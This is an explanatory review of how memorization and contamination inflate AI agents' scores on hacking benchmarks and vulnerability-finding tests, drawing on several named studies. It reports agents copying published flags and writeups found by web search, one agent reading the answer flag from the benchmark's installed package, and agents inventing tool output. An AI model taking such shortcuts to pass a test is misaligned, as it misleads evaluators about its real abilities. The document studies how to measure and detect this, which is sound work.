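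A challenge that is hard for people may be easy for an agent. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (Tang, Janis and colleagues, 2026) compared human teams and agents on the same new challenges. About 92% of the agents solved one logic challenge, compared with about 44% of the human teams. The human teams had the higher success rate in reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does). Weights based on human competitions can't capture such differences.

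Neither a harder mix of challenge types nor one very hard event is enough to explain the gap. On the archive, average success ranged from 4.8% in forensics (recovering evidence from files) to 26.7% in the miscellaneous category, and the second-lowest category was cryptography at 10.3%. Even if all the other live challenges were in cryptography, forensics would have to make up more than 70% of the live set for the mix alone to bring the average down to 6.3%. Five of the six combinations scored nothing in SekaiCTF, but leaving that event out would raise the live average to no more than 7.9%.

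The live challenges could still have been harder within each category. A better check would match archived and live challenges by the share of human teams that solved each one, although this too measures difficulty for humans rather than models. Testers could also compare two models with different training cutoffs, as with CVEs. The 2025 events are now archived, so a model trained later may have seen their writeups, but GPT-4.1 could not have.

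### Newer agents in live competitions

All three models were old by late 2026, and Lee and colleagues could no longer use Claude 3.5 Sonnet in one of their later runs. Newer agents have done far better on challenges without public solutions. Tang and colleagues tested twelve combinations of model and agent on 17 challenges written for a 24-hour university competition. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a proprietary agent, solved 12 and would have placed second among the human teams. With only 17 challenges, the 95% confidence interval for its solve rate is about 45% to 90%.

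The result also depended heavily on the agent. The same model solved 11 challenges in Claude Code but only 3 in the agent that accompanies Cybench. Lee and colleagues' $3 limit probably also held their agents back, since 45% of the failed attempts on the archive ended when they reached that limit.

Other strong results come from the agents' own developers. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports that the agent CAI solved 19 of 20 challenges and came first among the AI teams in a live "AI vs Human" event run by Palisade Research and Hack The Box, a hacking-practice company. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (2025) reports that CAI placed in the top ten in a contest on industrial systems, although people had to step in on some challenges.

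None of these studies tests the same agent on both live challenges and matched archived ones, so they don't measure how much memorization inflates archived scores. They do show that an agent can score highly without memorization, and they suggest that a given amount of memorization now adds less because agents can solve more challenges without it. If an agent has memorized the flags for 9% of a test, it gains about 8 points when it would otherwise solve 6% of the challenges, but less than 3 points when it would otherwise solve 70%.

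### Telling agents not to use what they know

Lee and colleagues also tried to suppress memory through the prompt. They told D-CIPHER, "Do not use any pre-trained knowledge or direct information about this assignment," and to rely on its own reasoning. They tested this version on the 180 archived challenges with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| | Normal prompt | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
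| GPT-4.1 | 26 solved | 17 solved |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23 solved | 18 solved |
| Both, out of 360 | 49 (13.6%) | 35 (9.7%) |

The total fell by 3.9 percentage points, or 29% of the original score. Lee and colleagues conclude that a significant part of D-CIPHER's success probably came from contamination.

The fall could be chance. If the two runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is

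√[(0.136 × 0.864 + 0.097 × 0.903) / 360] ≈ 0.024

or 2.4 points. The observed fall is about 1.6 standard errors, and a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten.

Assuming independence is probably too cautious, because both versions were tested on the same challenges. A challenge-by-challenge comparison could give a clearer answer. For example, if the instruction caused 22 failures and 8 new successes, the net loss of 14 would be about 2.6 standard errors. Lee and colleagues report only the totals. Their figures for the normal prompt are identical to those in the main experiment, so they seem to have reused those results and run only the new version. Anything else that changed between the runs could therefore have affected the result.

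Even a real drop in performance may not come from lost recall. Lee and colleagues meant to allow ordinary security knowledge, but their instruction bans "any" pre-trained knowledge, and a model that followed it literally would have little knowledge left to use. In *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested five models on 3,992 questions about techniques from CTF writeups. The models did well when the questions were multiple-choice, and Ji and colleagues conclude that the models had learned most of this knowledge in pretraining. A solver needs such knowledge for new challenges as well as old ones.

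The instruction may also leave some recall in place, because it doesn't remove the memory and models can't easily distinguish between ideas recalled from a writeup and ideas worked out from the problem. The true effect of memory could therefore be larger or smaller than 3.9 points.

The experiment lacks a control that gives the same instruction on live challenges. If scores fell there by a similar proportion, the instruction must be hurting problem-solving in general. The live results under the normal prompt allow a partial comparison. GPT-4.1 and Gemini solved 5.4% of the live challenges with D-CIPHER, so even if the instruction removed only recall, it closed a little under half of the gap between their archived and live scores.

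### Agents that looked up flags and writeups

In a separate experiment, Lee and colleagues gave D-CIPHER a web-search tool and ran it on the archive with all three models. Its average score rose from 12.59% (68 solves out of 540) to 24.07% (130 solves). In the logs, they found 71 attempts to use a published answer. The agent copied a flag in 63 and used a writeup in the other 8.

In one case, the agent installed the benchmark's software package, which contains the answers, and read the flag from it without needing to study the challenge.

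All 71 cases are lookups, so they do not show that a model remembered anything. They could account for the whole improvement of 62 solves. If each lookup produced a solve on a different challenge or with a different model, only 59 solves would remain, fewer than D-CIPHER achieved without the web. But Lee and colleagues do not report how many lookups succeeded, and the agent could have solved some of those challenges anyway.

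The set-up encouraged this behaviour because the prompt required the agent to begin with a web search, and its example plan included research on "techniques and solutions". Lee and colleagues defend the requirement by pointing out that human players also search the web during competitions. But a player in a live event can find only general advice and similar past challenges, while an agent working on a challenge from 2018 can find its solution.

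Some searches were legitimate. For one 2023 challenge, the agent read general guides to common flaws, then studied the program and found a way to make it print the flag. D-CIPHER solved the same challenge without a search. Cutting off web access would stop agents from looking up solutions, but it would also block legitimate searches, which is one reason Lee and colleagues prefer live competitions.

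*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, July 2026) misreports these experiments. The 71 lookups came from the agent with web search, and the 29% fall in the success rate came from the separate experiment with the changed prompt. The survey calls the lookups "memorization events" in which agents retrieved flags from training data, and says the success rate fell by 29% once Lee and colleagues excluded them. One chart caption also gives the fall as 29 percentage points, which is impossible for an agent that had solved only 13.6% of the challenges.

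Totals such as these also don't show which challenges an agent solved through its own work, as *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) points out. Determining that requires reading the agents' traces.

### Training on past competitions on purpose

Models can pick up CTF material by accident, but researchers also train them on it deliberately. In 2025, Zhuo and colleagues at Amazon's AWS AI Labs built two training sets from CTF material, both made up of trajectories, which are step-by-step records of an agent's reasoning, its commands and the results. They fine-tuned open models on these sets and tested the resulting models on InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF Bench and Cybench.

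For CTF-Dojo, Zhuo and colleagues turned 658 archived challenges, from competitions held between 2011 and 2025, into working environments. They had two language models attempt the challenges, sometimes with a writeup as a hint. The models solved 274, and keeping at most two successful trajectories for each left 486.

*Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) generated 9,464 simulated trajectories from 6,188 writeups of 4,610 challenges, without running the original programs. One language model played the contestant and saw only the challenge. Another, which had the writeup and the flag, imitated the computer's responses and could give small hints when the contestant got stuck.

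Both training sets improved Qwen3-32B, an open model:

| | InterCode-CTF | NYU CTF Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 65.9% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| After CTF-Dojo | 83.5% | 10.4% | 17.5% |
| After Cyber-Zero | 82.4% | 13.5% | 17.5% |

Zhuo and colleagues removed test items from both sets, but in different ways. For CTF-Dojo, they removed by hand three challenges that were also in the test benchmarks. They also deleted flags from the writeups, removed the hints from the finished trajectories, and checked a fifth of the trajectories for traces of the hint text. These last steps stop the model from learning to expect a hint or copy its wording, but they don't address overlap with the tests.

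Zhuo and colleagues used a broader filter for Cyber-Zero, excluding all writeups from competitions that the test benchmarks cover. This should also remove writeups of related challenges from the same organisers, which a search for individual test items could miss. If the competition labels were correct, direct memorization of test solutions during fine-tuning is unlikely to have caused the improvement.

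Neither filter affects what Qwen3 learned in pretraining. As with VulKey, pretraining exposure can't explain the improvement by itself, but fine-tuning may have helped the model use what it already remembered. A model that remembers how to solve a CSAW challenge still fails if it can't operate the tools, and the trajectories teach it to operate them. On NYU CTF Bench, Cyber-Zero raised the number of solved challenges from 9 to 26 out of 192, and some of the 17 extra solves could be remembered solutions that the model had become able to carry out.

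He and colleagues also raise the possibility that models trained on past competitions become familiar with the format of the tests without becoming better at security in general. Live competitions would show whether the improvement depends on old solutions, but not whether it comes from familiarity with the format, which would also help in new competitions of the same kind. Zhuo and colleagues suggest using CTF-Dojo's tools to build a continuously updated benchmark from live competitions.

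## Reading agents' traces to see where each flag came from

A score on archived challenges counts any correct flag as a solve, however the agent obtained it. The agent's trace often shows whether it attacked the program, found the flag in a file, or produced it with no visible source.

### Agents that write their own tool output

An agent normally writes a command, waits while the surrounding software runs it, and then reads the output. The 2025 paper on EnIGMA, one of the two agents in the CTFusion comparison, describes runs in which the model instead wrote its reasoning, its commands and their supposed output in a single reply, sometimes ending with the correct flag. The paper calls this "soliloquizing". No command had run, so the flag could not have come from the challenge's files or server.

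Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) report EnIGMA's figures in *Hackers or Hallucinators?*, a survey and test of automated hacking agents. Soliloquizing occurred mainly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and affected 38.4% of its runs on InterCode-CTF. The rate of "solution leakage" was 14.1%, though Peng and colleagues do not say whether this is a share of all runs. They suggest the leakage is linked to the benchmark's age, since older challenges are more likely to be in the training data. InterCode-CTF takes its 100 tasks from picoCTF, a public competition with many published solutions.

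A correct flag with no source in the environment is strong evidence of recall, because flags are hard to guess. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the logs of its past tests in 2025. On Cybench, all 14 models it analyzed had tried at least once to guess a flag by combining words or clues from the challenge prompt, and none of the guesses was right.

Soliloquizing alone is weak evidence of memorization. Peng and colleagues describe it as a breakdown that happens when a model faces a difficult task, and the output a model invents can contain an invented flag as easily as a memorized one. Agents also submit wrong flags without soliloquizing. In Peng and colleagues' tests, several agents decoded a string on a web page into `{I'm_a_Script_Kiddie}` and took it for the flag. Their table lists 28 cases of wrong flags, from six of the 13 agents they compared.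 The tests used original challenges that the company XBOW had commissioned and kept private until release.

A tester can also ask a model for the flag directly. *Reveree* (Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues, 2026) tested nine Claude and GPT-5 models this way on 88 reverse-engineering challenges from picoCTF and NYU CTF Bench. The models received only each challenge's description, without the program or any tools. They reproduced some picoCTF flags, which fits the leakage on InterCode-CTF, but showed very little recall of flags from NYU CTF Bench.

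That second result makes it less likely that recalled flags explain the gap Lee and colleagues found between NYU CTF Bench and live challenges, although Benkraouda and colleagues tested newer models and only one type of challenge.

### How CTF-Abacus reads a trace

In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, published in August 2026, Milner, Shao and colleagues used a system called CTF-Abacus to trace the origin of flags across four benchmarks: InterCode-CTF, Cybench, a Hack The Box collection and CTFTiny. They ran three models from US companies (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and three from Chinese companies (DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen 3.7 Max and GLM 5.2) in the D-CIPHER agent, with a limit of $3 per attempt. This gave 1,435 attempts at 240 challenges.

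CTF-Abacus turns each trace into a verdict as follows:

1. It merges the logs of D-CIPHER's planner and executors into one sequence of steps, each consisting of a command and its output.
2. A language model labels each step with a technique and one of five phases from a standard for penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for a system's weaknesses). The phases run from preparation through information gathering, vulnerability analysis and exploitation to whatever follows a successful attack.
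3. The language model identifies the exploitation act, the first step that genuinely exploits the target.
4. The program searches for the first appearance of the flag and records whether it was in output from the challenge environment, in an external source or only in the model's reasoning.
5. It compares the order of these events.

Suppose an agent sends a malicious database query at step 14 and the server returns the flag at step 15. The exploit came first, so CTF-Abacus counts a genuine solve. If the flag had appeared at step 3, when the agent was listing files, it would count an "undemonstrated exploit". The full set of categories is:

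| Verdict | Where the flag first appears |
|---|---|
| Genuine solve | In the target's output, after an exploitation act |
| Undemonstrated exploit | In the target's output, with no exploitation act before it |
| Looked up | In an external source, such as a writeup |
| Agent reasoning | Only in the model's own reasoning |
| Unsolved | Nowhere |

People then read every case in which the flag first appeared in the model's reasoning. They labeled each flag as derived (the model worked it out without running anything), recalled (from training), leaked (from text elsewhere in the run), guessed, or unclear.

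Finding the flag in a trace takes only a text search, but identifying the exploitation act takes judgement, and CTF-Abacus has no reference solutions. Milner and colleagues therefore used two judges from different companies, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and report most results from Claude's verdicts. Security researchers also judged a 10% sample (92 cases) without seeing the system's verdicts. They agreed with 93.5% of the "genuine solve" verdicts and 86.7% of the "undemonstrated exploit" verdicts.

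These percentages fit 72 of 77 genuine solves and 13 of 15 undemonstrated exploits, which would match the proportions in the full results. With only 15 cases, the true agreement on undemonstrated exploits could be from about 62% to 96%.

Milner and colleagues also tried a simpler method, detecting shortcuts from keywords in the command that first produced the flag, but it failed. The detector marked as shortcuts 28.2% of the solves that had a demonstrated exploit and 29.0% of those without adequate evidence, so it barely distinguished the two groups. A command such as `strings ./binary`, which prints the readable text in a compiled program, may be a sensible start to an analysis, or it may print a flag that the organisers forgot to hide.

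### How many flags came from memory

The agents recovered 1,056 flags. Depending on the benchmark, a demonstrated exploit backed between 62% and 87% of them, with Cybench at the bottom and CTFTiny at the top. The counts below combine the published totals with counts worked out from the published percentages:

| Origin of the flag | Flags | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated exploit | 770 | 72.9% |
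| Readable in the environment without an exploit | 151 | 14.3% |
| Derived in the model's reasoning | 115 | 10.9% |
| Recalled from training | 9 | 0.9% |
| Looked up | 8 | 0.8% |
| Leaked, guessed or unclear (one each) | 3 | 0.3% |

The recalled share is 9/1,056, or 0.85%. Without these nine flags, the overall success rate would fall by about 0.6 percentage points.

An unverified solve therefore does not always indicate contamination. Of the 286 flags with no demonstrated exploit behind them, only 3% were recalled. In more than half of the cases, the agent simply read a flag left in view in the challenge, which it could do without having seen the challenge in training. All six models did this on a Cybench challenge called `robust_cbc`. CAISI found a similar fault in its own copy of Cybench, where agents had discovered a flag in a configuration file that the testers had included by accident.

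Milner and colleagues also rescored the models, counting only demonstrated exploits. Every model's score fell by 17.4% to 22.6%, and the ranking changed. The rescoring excludes the 115 derived flags as well as the shortcuts, so it lowers scores much more than a correction for memory alone would.

One recalled flag came from the InterCode-CTF challenge `msc_7`. The player has to download a program and run it with its help option, which reveals the flag. DeepSeek V4 Pro identified these steps, but every download failed because the agent could not reach the host. It searched the local files and found only empty ones. It then called the challenge "well-known" and gave the correct flag.

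The correct flag is the evidence here, and the claim to know the challenge adds little. *Feyospace-v1* (2026), which describes the training of cybersecurity models, makes the same distinction in its instructions for auditing traces. Auditors must never infer cheating from a remark such as "I remember this task" without concrete supporting evidence. ChatGPT has written convincing advisories for made-up CVE numbers, which suggests that models can also claim to remember tasks they do not.

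The count of nine could be too low because a model may remember a flag and then write a plausible derivation that leads to it. Reviewers could easily count such a flag as derived. If all 127 flags that first appeared in the reasoning were recalled, the share would rise to 12%. That is very unlikely, because many of these flags can be worked out from the material provided. In the reverse-engineering challenge `rev-76`, all six models derived the flag without running an attack.

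Second, a model that can solve a challenge has little need to state a remembered flag. Memory was visible in `msc_7` because the download had failed. If it had worked, DeepSeek could have run the program and read the flag from its output, and the trace would not have shown that the model already knew it. The models may therefore remember more flags than the nine that agents visibly produced from memory. This matters less for the score, since an agent that would have solved the challenge anyway would get the same score without remembering the flag.

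### Remembering the flag and remembering the solution

The main limit of CTF-Abacus is that some of the 770 genuine solves may rely on memorized writeups. A model may remember the flaw and the exploit from a writeup but not the flag. If it runs the exploit, the flag appears in the target's output after an exploitation act, so CTF-Abacus counts a genuine solve, even though the model may not have been able to find the flaw or design the exploit by itself.

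In an invented example, a challenge provides a compiled program that reads the player's name into a 64-byte buffer without checking its length. An unused function in the program prints the contents of `flag.txt`. The return address, which determines where the program continues after reading the name, is 72 bytes from the start of the buffer, after the buffer's 64 bytes and another saved value of 8 bytes. The solution in an old writeup is to send 72 filler bytes followed by the address of the unused function.

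A tester puts a new flag in `flag.txt` and leaves the program alone. In a second version, the tester also enlarges the buffer to 80 bytes, so that the return address is 88 bytes from its start. Three agents try both versions:

| What the agent remembers | New flag, same program | New flag, larger buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Only the old flag | Its remembered flag is wrong | Its remembered flag is wrong |
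| The writeup's exploit | Sends 72 bytes and the address, and gets the new flag | The exploit fails, and it has to find the new distance |
| Nothing | Finds the distance of 72 bytes, and gets the new flag | Finds the distance of 88 bytes, and gets the new flag |

In the first version, the second and third agents send the same input and receive the same flag, and both would count as genuine solvers, although only the third had to discover the flaw. The larger buffer distinguishes them better because it breaks the remembered exploit without making the challenge harder for an agent that has never seen it. The second agent still has an advantage, since it knows that the name field overflows and which function to call.

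If each run uses a new random flag, an accepted flag cannot have come from memory or from the text of a writeup. The agent may still have remembered the method or looked it up during the run instead of working it out itself.

The flag is easy to change in some challenges. In CTF-Dojo, Zhuo and colleagues changed it for each run when a challenge generated its flag at startup. Other challenges hide the flag inside a fixed file, such as an image or an encrypted message, so the tester has to rebuild that file to change the flag.

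Changing the surface of the code has a similar limit, because a remembered exploit strategy would still work on the altered version. Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026), in *Capture the Flags*, built a tool that rewrites the source code of Python challenges from Cybench and InterCode-CTF but keeps the exploit strategy the same. They tested 13 combinations of model and settings and found that renaming and added code made little difference. Benkraouda and colleagues likewise found that most solves survived when they renamed or paraphrased the challenge. These results suggest that the agents did not depend on the exact original text.

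Stronger rewriting lowered success in Honarvar and colleagues' tests, but they attribute the drop to the more sophisticated tools an agent needs to read heavily disguised code. A lower score is therefore not clear evidence of memorization either.

### Looking for remembered steps in a trace

*CryptanalysisBench* shows how testers can look for a remembered method. Fluri, Shafran and colleagues (2026) asked five models to break real encryption schemes and related designs, most of them from public competitions to set US standards. Researchers had already found practical attacks on 49 of the schemes. The agent received the scheme's source code and had to write an attack script. The testers then ran the script again with fresh random secrets, so a memorized key would not work.

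The models broke between 65% and 86% of these 49 schemes. Fresh secrets do not stop a model from using a published attack, since a good attack works on any key. Fluri and colleagues therefore read the traces of the successful runs to see whether the model had recalled each attack from a paper or worked it out from the source code. In many cases, the model had exploited a different weakness from the published one or used a variant of the known attack. Such differences are better evidence of analysis than a correct answer, although a model could have remembered the variant from another paper.

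In the failed runs, the models usually identified the right kind of weakness or the intended attack, but used up their budget before turning it into working code. So knowing the attack was often not enough to succeed, whether the model had remembered it or worked it out.

If an agent in a CTF trace uses a specific detail that it could not yet have found, that would be a useful sign that it remembered the solution. In the buffer example, the second agent might send exactly 72 bytes and the right address in its first command, without having opened the program. A general idea such as trying a long input would not count, because that is ordinary security knowledge.

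CTF-Abacus does not check for such details, but its phase labels roughly indicate how often agents attack without much visible analysis. Only 46.1% of the solves with a demonstrated exploit included a step labelled as vulnerability analysis. Remembered solutions could explain some of the rest. However, many of the challenges are easy enough to need little analysis, and the judges may have labelled reading code as information gathering, which accounts for 52% of all steps.

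Benkraouda and colleagues scored traces in more detail, dividing reverse engineering into eight stages, from identifying the file type to submitting the flag. A language model was used to judge, without being given the run's outcome, whether the agent had understood the program's logic and the conditions a correct input must meet. In successful runs, agents typically moved from analysis to writing a program that produced the answer, while in failed runs they kept returning to analysis. An agent that remembered the solution would also write that program, perhaps sooner, so the pattern does not distinguish recall from skill.

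Testers could better judge whether agents remembered solutions by comparing traces from archived challenges with traces from new ones of similar difficulty. If agents skipped the analysis or used unexplained details much more often on the archived challenges, memorization would be the likely reason.

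## Tests on vulnerabilities that had never been published

A model cannot recall the description or fix of a vulnerability if neither was public when its training ended. The private flaws in Teamscale met this condition, but there were only 35, all in one company's product. Two larger tests followed. In 2025, organisers planted a known number of new vulnerabilities in real projects. In 2026, a model searched the current code of the Firefox browser for unreported flaws, whose total number was unknown.

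### Sixty-three planted vulnerabilities

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge (AIxCC) from 2023 to 2025, a competition for systems that find and fix vulnerabilities without human help. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the final. Organisers and members of competing teams, including the winning team, helped write it.

The organisers built 48 scored challenges from 24 open-source projects, such as curl and the network analyser Wireshark, and seven teams' systems worked on them for about 143 hours. The challenges contained 63 vulnerabilities, 40 in C and 23 in Java. The systems had to search a whole codebase for 33 of these, while for the other 30 they also received a proposed code change that introduced or exposed the flaw. Systems scored points mainly for inputs that triggered a flaw and for patches that fixed it.

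Under DARPA's *AIxCC Final Competition Procedures and Scoring Guide* (2025), the organisers kept every challenge secret until the round began, including which projects they had chosen. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's description of its system, reports that the competing systems also had no internet access except to approved language models and the resources needed to build software.

The organisers wrote most of the 63 vulnerabilities by hand and modelled them on old public bugs. A few were real, previously unknown flaws that they came across while preparing the challenges. The organisers' notes in DARPA's *Littoral Bonsai* explain the origins of four of the 63 vulnerabilities, all in systemd, which starts and manages services on many Linux computers. One is in a feature that the organisers added, one is a disguised backdoor, and two re-create bugs from the public OSS-Fuzz tracker.

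In one of the re-created bugs, a function that frees memory no longer clears the variable that pointed to it, so the program frees the same memory twice. A model might recognise this mistake because it remembered the original bug report or because it knew how systemd normally frees memory. A model therefore can't recall the description or patch of a newly written bug, but related public material may still help it.

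Together, the teams found 54 of the 63 vulnerabilities (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). These totals count every vulnerability that at least one system found or patched, so they don't show how well any single system did. Individual results are also hard to interpret because several systems broke down. One Wireshark challenge needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably contributed to two teams' failures.

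### What the language models added

The competing systems combined language models with fuzzing, which needs no knowledge of past vulnerabilities. To see how much fuzzing could do alone, Zhang and colleagues ran it on the same challenges without a language model. The last row of this table follows from the others:

| | C | Java | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | 40 | 23 | 63 |
| Found by fuzzing alone | 30 | 4 | 34 |
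| Found by a competing system but not by fuzzing alone | 8 | 14 | 22 |
| Found by neither | 2 | 5 | 7 |

The 22 vulnerabilities in the third row, 76% of the 29 that fuzzing alone missed, are better evidence of the models' skill than the total of 54. Zhang and colleagues credit the language models with most of this advantage, since few teams had improved their fuzzers in other ways. Some flaws could be reached only with compressed or specially encoded input, and the models could work out the format from the source code. However, 15 of the 22 were in challenges that included the code change, which showed the system where to look.

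Zhang and colleagues also measured how well a model could repair vulnerabilities without memory of a published fix. They gave a simple patching agent the crash reports and triggering inputs and ran it on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose training data ended in October 2024. The agent wrote 57 patches that passed every automated check, including the project's own tests. Two experts then read the patches and rejected 26 as wrong, leaving 31 vulnerabilities correctly fixed.

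If the 57 patches were for 57 different vulnerabilities, as these totals suggest, the agent would have scored 90% on the automated checks and 49% after expert review. Codex's 97.3% on the public bugs in SEC-bench also came from an automated check, which was less demanding. So an older model could come close to Codex's score on bugs whose patches it could not have memorized. This supports the earlier estimate that recall adds little to such scores, although the planted bugs may have been easier to patch.

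### Planted bugs and real ones

DARPA promised in its guide that the vulnerabilities would mimic real ones. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, examined the six planted in curl. In *AIxCC curl details* (2025), he describes three null-pointer errors in code for invented network protocols, including one called "totallyfineprotocl". Another bug copied a web header of any length into a 64-byte buffer. He considered all six "rather straight forward" and suspected that many current tools could find them, though he had not looked closely at the other projects.

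Two of the six curl bugs, however, were not found by any team. Triggering them required an input that went through several steps of encryption or encoding, and the models made mistakes in those steps. Such bugs can be hard to trigger even when they are obvious in the code. Other planted bugs were unrealistically easy to fix. Three were backdoors marked with the word "flag" that a system only had to delete.

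Stenberg had heard that the organisers' general idea was to put back flaws from old CVEs, and he did not know why they had not done so for curl. Old flaws would have been more realistic, but models could have trained on their descriptions and patches.

Planted bugs, unlike real ones, can also be given away by their differences from the original project's public code. A model that remembers curl well might notice that a protocol handler does not belong there, even if it has never seen a description of the bug. This would help most in the challenges that required searching the whole codebase.

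The teams' systems also found real vulnerabilities that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18 in August 2025, Zhang and colleagues count 25 in ten projects, and OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, reports that the security firm Ada Logics confirmed 27. The later totals are probably higher because checking continued after the event. Some of the vulnerabilities may have been found by fuzzing rather than by a language model.

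### After a private test is published

Shen and colleagues point out that writing vulnerabilities by hand is expensive. A hand-written test also loses its main advantage once its answers are public. For example, DARPA's notes on the systemd challenge explain the cause of each bug and, for some bugs, which fix a maintainer would accept, so a model trained on those notes could recall the answers.

The hacking challenges that XBOW commissioned have the same problem. Peng and colleagues chose challenges from this set to minimise contamination, but once XBOW released them, newer models could have trained on the challenges and other people's solutions.

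Benchmark authors can reduce this risk with a canary string, a unique random string that they put in every file. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove the files that contain it. Testers can also use the string in a completion probe. A model that completes the string correctly has almost certainly trained on a copy.

Failure to complete the string is much weaker evidence than success. The model may have trained on the file without memorizing the string, or on a copy of the challenge that left the string out. Writeups by other people usually leave it out too, and a writeup is more useful to a model than the original file.

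### Claude and the current Firefox code

In 2026, Anthropic reported that doubts about memorization had changed the design of one of its tests. In late 2025, its researchers noticed that Claude Opus 4.5 was close to solving every task in CyberGym, where the best agents had solved about 20% earlier that year. They wanted a harder test, so they collected old Firefox CVEs and asked Claude to find them in older versions of the browser.

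Claude Opus 4.6 reproduced a high percentage of the CVEs, though Anthropic does not give the figure. The researchers were unsure how far to trust this result because some of them might have been in the training data. They therefore had Claude look for new vulnerabilities in the current version of Firefox, starting with the part that runs JavaScript.

After 20 minutes, Claude reported a use-after-free error. Three Anthropic researchers confirmed it and sent it, with Claude's patch, to Mozilla, which develops Firefox. By then Claude had found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser. Over two weeks, it examined nearly 6,000 C++ files, and Anthropic submitted 112 reports. The reports included 22 vulnerabilities, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity.

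The share of reports that were security flaws, 22 of 112, does not measure Claude's accuracy, because Mozilla had asked Anthropic to send every crash, including those that might have no security implications. Anthropic sells Claude and has an interest in a good result, so Mozilla's part in the work matters. According to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026), several Mozilla engineering teams checked the reports and wrote patches.

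Anthropic writes that bugs in the current version "by definition can't have been reported before". That is slightly too strong, since a public bug tracker can list a flaw for months before anyone fixes it. In AIxCC, a project's maintainers found and patched one of the real vulnerabilities at the same time as the competitors. But bugs that were already reported but not yet fixed are unlikely to account for many of the 22.

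The researchers then gave Claude the bugs it had found and asked it to write exploits that could read and write a file on the target computer. Claude had no published exploits to recall. It succeeded in only two cases in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000. Both exploits worked only because the test version of Firefox lacked some of the browser's normal protections. Finding new bugs was evidently much easier for this model than exploiting them.

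A newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, found many more. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that Firefox 150 included fixes for 271 bugs the model found, 180 of them rated high severity. Mozilla bases these ratings on the kind of memory error and does not usually check whether an attacker could exploit it. Mozilla describes one bug that was 15 years old and another that was 20. The models had probably trained on the code containing these flaws, but without labels marking it as vulnerable.

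### Why a count of new bugs is not a success rate

Korda and Evron argue that scanners based on language models should be judged by the previously unknown vulnerabilities they find. A confirmed new bug shows that the model can do more than recall published answers, so in the inflation formula, *u* (the success rate without memory) must be above zero.

The number of bugs found does not determine *u*, because nobody knows how many the model missed. The 22 vulnerabilities it found in Firefox would be 44% of a total of 50, but only 4.4% of 500. Mozilla's later finds suggest that the share was small. If all 271 of those bugs were already in the code that Claude Opus 4.6 searched, it had found at most 22 of 293, or about 8%, and Mozilla expects to find more. The share could be higher, because some of the 271 may have been in newer code or in files the model did not examine.

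Korda and Evron's own scanner, OpenAnt, has the same problem. In OpenSSL, it narrows 15,232 functions to 390 that outside input can reach, and then to 49 for full analysis. A test on old CVEs would show how many known bugs this filtering discards, but a search for unknown bugs can't show how many it missed.

Two independent searches could give a rough estimate of the total number of bugs. If one search finds 50 bugs, another finds 40, and 10 appear in both, the estimate is 50 × 40 / 10, or 200. Searches tend to find the same easy bugs, though, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

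A model that can find new bugs may still score too high on an older benchmark because it memorized part of that benchmark. Anthropic's experiment does not show how much memorization helped on the old Firefox CVEs, because it has no success rate for either the old bugs or the new ones.

### Using old patches to find new bugs

Security researchers often begin with a known patch. They look for variants, which are other places where programmers made the same mistake, or check whether the patch blocks every way of reaching the flaw. A language model could do the same with patches it remembers from training, so it may still be relying on a published vulnerability when it finds an unpublished one.

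A model that finds a new bug by recalling a specific patch for a similar old one is using memorization. This does not inflate its score on new bugs, because its training data included a related item but not the test item. Its memory of old patches will remain useful on other new code with similar mistakes.

Mozilla describes a likely case of a model trying an old method. In recent years, several researchers had escaped Firefox's sandbox, which isolates the code of web pages, through "prototype pollution". In this attack, a hostile page alters an object from which other JavaScript objects inherit properties, which changes how more privileged code behaves. In response, Mozilla made these shared objects unchangeable by default. In the logs of their AI searches, its engineers saw many attempts to escape the same way, all of which failed because of this change.

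The logs do not show whether the idea came from memorized reports about Firefox or from general knowledge of prototype pollution as a technique. If Mozilla had fixed only the reported cases, the same approach might have uncovered new vulnerabilities.

A system can also find variants without any memory of past bugs. One AIxCC project, shadowsocks, had five similar buffer overflows in one large function. Three teams' systems fixed some of these overflows without finding inputs that triggered them, because their patches corrected every instance of the pattern. The systems could have recognised the pattern from the code they were given.

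Some tests deliberately require knowledge of published vulnerabilities. One of the XBOW challenges that Peng and colleagues used is built around a known CVE. In about 57% of the runs on this kind of task, the agent matched the target to the right CVE but failed to build a working attack. Recalling the CVE is part of the task, since a human tester would also be expected to know it or look it up.

Whether an agent's memory of published vulnerabilities should count toward its score depends on what the score is meant to predict. If a company wants to know how well an agent can attack servers that still run unpatched software, the agent's knowledge of published exploits is part of the threat and should count. For a company that wants to know how well the agent will find flaws in its unreleased code, recall of old patches should count when it helps the agent find similar flaws, but recall of the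 test's answers should not.
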